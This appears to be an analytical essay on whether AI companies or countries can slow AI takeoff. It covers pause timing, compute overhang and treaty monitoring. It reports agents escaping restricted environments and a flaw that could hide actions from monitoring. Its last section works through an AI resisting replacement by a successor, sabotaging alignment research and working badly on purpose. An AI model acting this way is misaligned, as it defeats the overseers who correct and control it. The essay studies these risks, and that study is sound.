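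The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

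This review blocked the next step and found real problems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

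None of these pauses has visibly affected capability trends. METR still found Anthropic progressing at about twice its earlier pace. During that assessment, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, according to ETV Bharat.

The pauses were probably too short to show up in the data. OpenAI's two add up to 25 days, or 7% of a year. If all progress had stopped on those days, an index that normally rises by 15 points a year would have lost about one point. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's speed-up, from 1.5 to 2.8, is far too wide to reveal a change of that size. The effect would also appear late, since the training that stopped in September would have gone into models that might not reach customers for months. No outsider has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI.

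The same pause would matter much more in a fast takeoff. Eleven days is 7% of the five months of research and training in the earlier example, but almost three quarters of the half month that work would take once AI made it ten times as fast.

### Spending a lead

A developer that is ahead can pause for a while without losing first place. Ajeya Cotra, in an interview summarised by Wilbin, says that nearly every frontier company plans something similar. Once AI starts to automate AI research, the company would shift much of its AI labour from speeding up progress further to working on the problems AI creates.

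Daniel Kokotajlo polled an audience on how much AI companies would slow down for safety. About 100 people answered by a show of hands, roughly 40% of them from frontier AI companies, he recalled in The Diary Of A CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026). According to Qubit's Hungarian article *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, he asked how many months ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to proceed more safely. The typical answers were about three months and a third of the lead.

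A one-month delay would lengthen an 18-month takeoff by less than 6%. It would lengthen a four-month takeoff by a quarter, but that takeoff would still be hard.

A show of hands is weak evidence about what companies will do. People who attend a talk by Kokotajlo may be unusually worried about AI, and most of this audience did not work at a frontier company. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 already came close to a month, although they stopped only part of its work and followed embarrassing incidents.

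A leader may be able to stop for longer than its lead suggests, because followers learn from it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that makes some progress through its own research and some by picking up the leader's ideas. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of ideas to copy and slows down. If the follower had been keeping pace and its own research speed stays constant, then

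time until the follower catches up ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. If the two are equal, u is 1 and a three-month lead lasts about 4.2 months. If copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress, u is about 4 and the same lead lasts about six months, twice the original three. Nobody has measured the 80%. Gan chose it to fit the AI Futures Project's guess that a country with a lead of four to eight months could stop for about a year before its rival caught up.

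The AI Futures Project makes a related argument for restraint by the United States alone. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal.

### Danger that grows with time and danger that grows with progress

Gan's model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of holding a model from the danger of training a stronger one. A model in use might act against its developer's intentions, and the longer people use it, the more chances it has. A newly trained model may have properties that nobody expected, and that danger depends on how far capability advances, however long the advance takes. Safety knowledge reduces both:

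monthly danger = (danger of holding the model + danger per step × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, measured so that adding 0.69 to S halves the danger. If S stays at zero, slowing down increases the first kind of danger. It leaves the second unchanged, because the developer still takes every step.

Gan models the takeoff from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. As in his racing model, this takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, which also guessed that strict risk limits could lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan treats those limits as a one-year pause at the start of takeoff and calculates that each month of ordinary safety work would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger to produce that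 result.

The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly dangers, so 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39. If development resumes exactly as before, a short pause lowers the total when

m × A > w

In this condition, m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the danger still ahead and w is the monthly danger of holding the current model. At the start of takeoff, m × A is 0.086 × 1.39, or about 0.12, while w is only about 0.002, so a pause is clearly worthwhile. After month 15.9 a pause is no longer worthwhile, even though much of the danger still lies ahead, because the current model has become so dangerous that holding it for another month adds more danger than a month of safety work would remove.

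By this formula, the one-month delay that Kokotajlo's audience expected, if taken at the start, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72% with safety work continuing at its ordinary level. If the developer also moved all its compute for capability research to safety, the chance would fall to about 68%. A year's delay with all that compute moved to safety would lower it to 15%.

### Whether to slow down early or late

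The AI Futures Project thinks it matters most to slow down late in takeoff, when the danger is greater and smarter AI can help with safety research. Under Gan's formula, an early pause helps more, because knowledge gained early makes every later step safer. He tests the disagreement by assuming that safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, and that old safety knowledge loses value as newer models replace the ones it came from. The table shows the effect of a one-year pause in which compute is moved from capabilities to safety.

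| Productivity of safety research at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | If it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

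Waiting helps noticeably only if both changes happen, and even then the gain is three percentage points. But a threefold increase in productivity may be too small to test the AI Futures Project's view properly. In the same model, AI makes capability research ten times as productive for a given amount of compute. If it helped safety research as much, a later pause would look better.

A developer that plans to pause near the end could also easily overshoot, because the upper half of Gan's capability scale takes only the last three months at full speed.

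### When delay does not lower the risk

The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on published safety research. In Gan's scenario, a similar rule stretches takeoff from 18 months to 30. If nobody learned anything about safety in that time, the chance of catastrophe would rise by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that made developers do research with 21-month-old models would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay would come late in takeoff, when the models in use are most dangerous.

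Much safety research also makes AI more capable, so it is hard to judge what counts as safety work. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results, so that they would gain no advantage over competitors by using safety compute for something else. Its calculation assumes that the 25% devoted to safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% devoted to them directly.

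Gan asks whether a government could keep total risk below about 5% a month without delaying any advance by more than a year.

- Holding the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety knowledge. Reducing the danger that far takes about 5.8 halvings.
- With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months.
- The developer has 30 months, which is the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff plus the permitted year.

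If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 30 months, and no schedule could keep both promises. He finds a schedule that works if the research is at least 69% as productive. Under this schedule, the laboratory spends a year on safety alone, then repeats the original development path while putting its spare compute into more safety research. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers would get no service for 30 months, a loss Gan values at 13% of what they would otherwise have received over five years.

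The percentages depend on guesses about the danger of AI. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%, far below 75%. The comparison between danger and learning is more useful than the percentages because it applies at any level of risk. A pause helps most if the current model is fairly safe, much of the danger is still ahead, and researchers learn lessons that apply to stronger models.

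### Chips that accumulate during a pause

A laboratory can keep buying chips while it pauses capability research. In Gan's model, its compute doubles every six months even during the pause, so after a year it has four times as much. Research that once needed half of its compute now needs only an eighth. The laboratory can resume that research at the old pace and use the rest of its compute for safety, which is how the schedule above works.

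The laboratory could also resume with half of its enlarged stock and go faster than before. The pause itself creates this compute overhang, which lowers the risk in some of Gan's calculations. A year's pause at the start, during which nobody learns anything about safety, adds 0.03 to the total danger while the laboratory waits. But the laboratory then spends less time with the later, more dangerous models, which removes 0.20, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. If the pause starts after month 12.8, waiting adds more danger than the faster finish removes.

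That benefit is hard to rely on because it depends on the assumption that advancing twice as fast creates twice the danger each month for half as long. If people need a week to recognise a warning and respond, a model improving at double the speed will have advanced twice as far by the time they act. The danger each month would then more than double, and a fast restart could cancel the benefit of the pause. Gan acknowledges this problem, and the AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff when an international agreement ends. Companies could also spend a pause generating training data for later.

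Chips accumulated during a pause would help a rival too. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries agree to stop, and the follower can restart in secret. It would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year of buying chips, and 5.7 after two years. This leaves the leader less time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme, so both sides have to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth that cost after about 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Gan invented the values that the two countries place on winning and surviving, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict how long a treaty would last.

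Mutual restraint may also fail to reduce the risk even if nobody cheats. In the same model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 27% if both pause for a year. A two-year pause lowers it to 7%, but only if the first country to finish takeoff can end the danger from the other, for example by using its AI for defence. If the follower's programme instead runs to completion, the chance after a two-year pause is 79%. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader, so the pause does little good if the follower later completes a dangerous takeoff of its own.

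These results bear on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the scenario, but would have arrived in 2030 at full speed. Frontier development stops entirely from 2035 to 2040, a period much longer than the 19 or 32 months in Gan's example. The plan's chip counts and data centre inspections would make monitoring easier. In the model, catch-up time shrinks because compute keeps growing, so an agreement that also limited chip production would address the cause.

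A pause of that length would postpone the benefits of better AI, but not all economic growth. Semafor argues that even if frontier development stopped, existing AI could drive years of innovation as companies built more data centres and found more uses for it.

### Whether AI systems would hesitate to improve themselves

Caution might also come from the AI systems doing the research. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI would have much the same reason as people to fear a more capable successor. If nobody knows how to reliably give an AI the goals its maker intends (the alignment problem), the current AI can't be sure its successor will share its goals. A successor with different goals might shut it down or take its resources. An AI that understood this would not build a successor until it had solved the alignment problem.

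Suppose an AI expects to achieve half of what it wants if it stays as it is. A successor would achieve 90% of what the AI wants if it shared the AI's goals, and none of it otherwise. The AI should build the successor only if the chance that it will share those goals is above 56%. Salib's argument therefore works for an AI that is free to choose and expects to remain in charge of its future.

An AI inside a competing laboratory is in a different position, because its developer will probably replace it within months whatever it does. If the AI thinks that a successor built by people has a 10% chance of sharing its goals, it can expect to achieve only 9% of what it wants by refusing to help. It would do better to build the successor itself as soon as it thought it could beat those odds. The AI Futures Project worries that an AI might sabotage research to align the next model to itself. In that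 case, the AI's concern for its own goals would make takeoff more dangerous without slowing it down.

The argument also assumes that the AI has lasting goals and cares what happens to them. A system that just completes the tasks it receives would have no reason to hesitate. Anthropic already uses tens of thousands of agents for research and engineering. If one model refused, the developer could retrain it or use another. A model might instead work badly on purpose, which would be harder to detect.

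Many improvements do not require a successor with new goals. Copies can make the same model cheaper to run, give it better tools or design faster chips, and an AI worried about its successor could do all of this without risk to itself. Salib's objection applies mainly to training new models, which is also likely to produce the largest gains in ability.

Even an AI that did hesitate might not hesitate for long. It could assign many fast copies of itself to the alignment problem, inspect its own parameters, and run experiments on copies. If the problem took human researchers ten years and the copies worked 30 times as fast, they would need four months, or longer if they had to wait for experiments. A four-month delay is substantial in a takeoff of a few months but small in one of several years.
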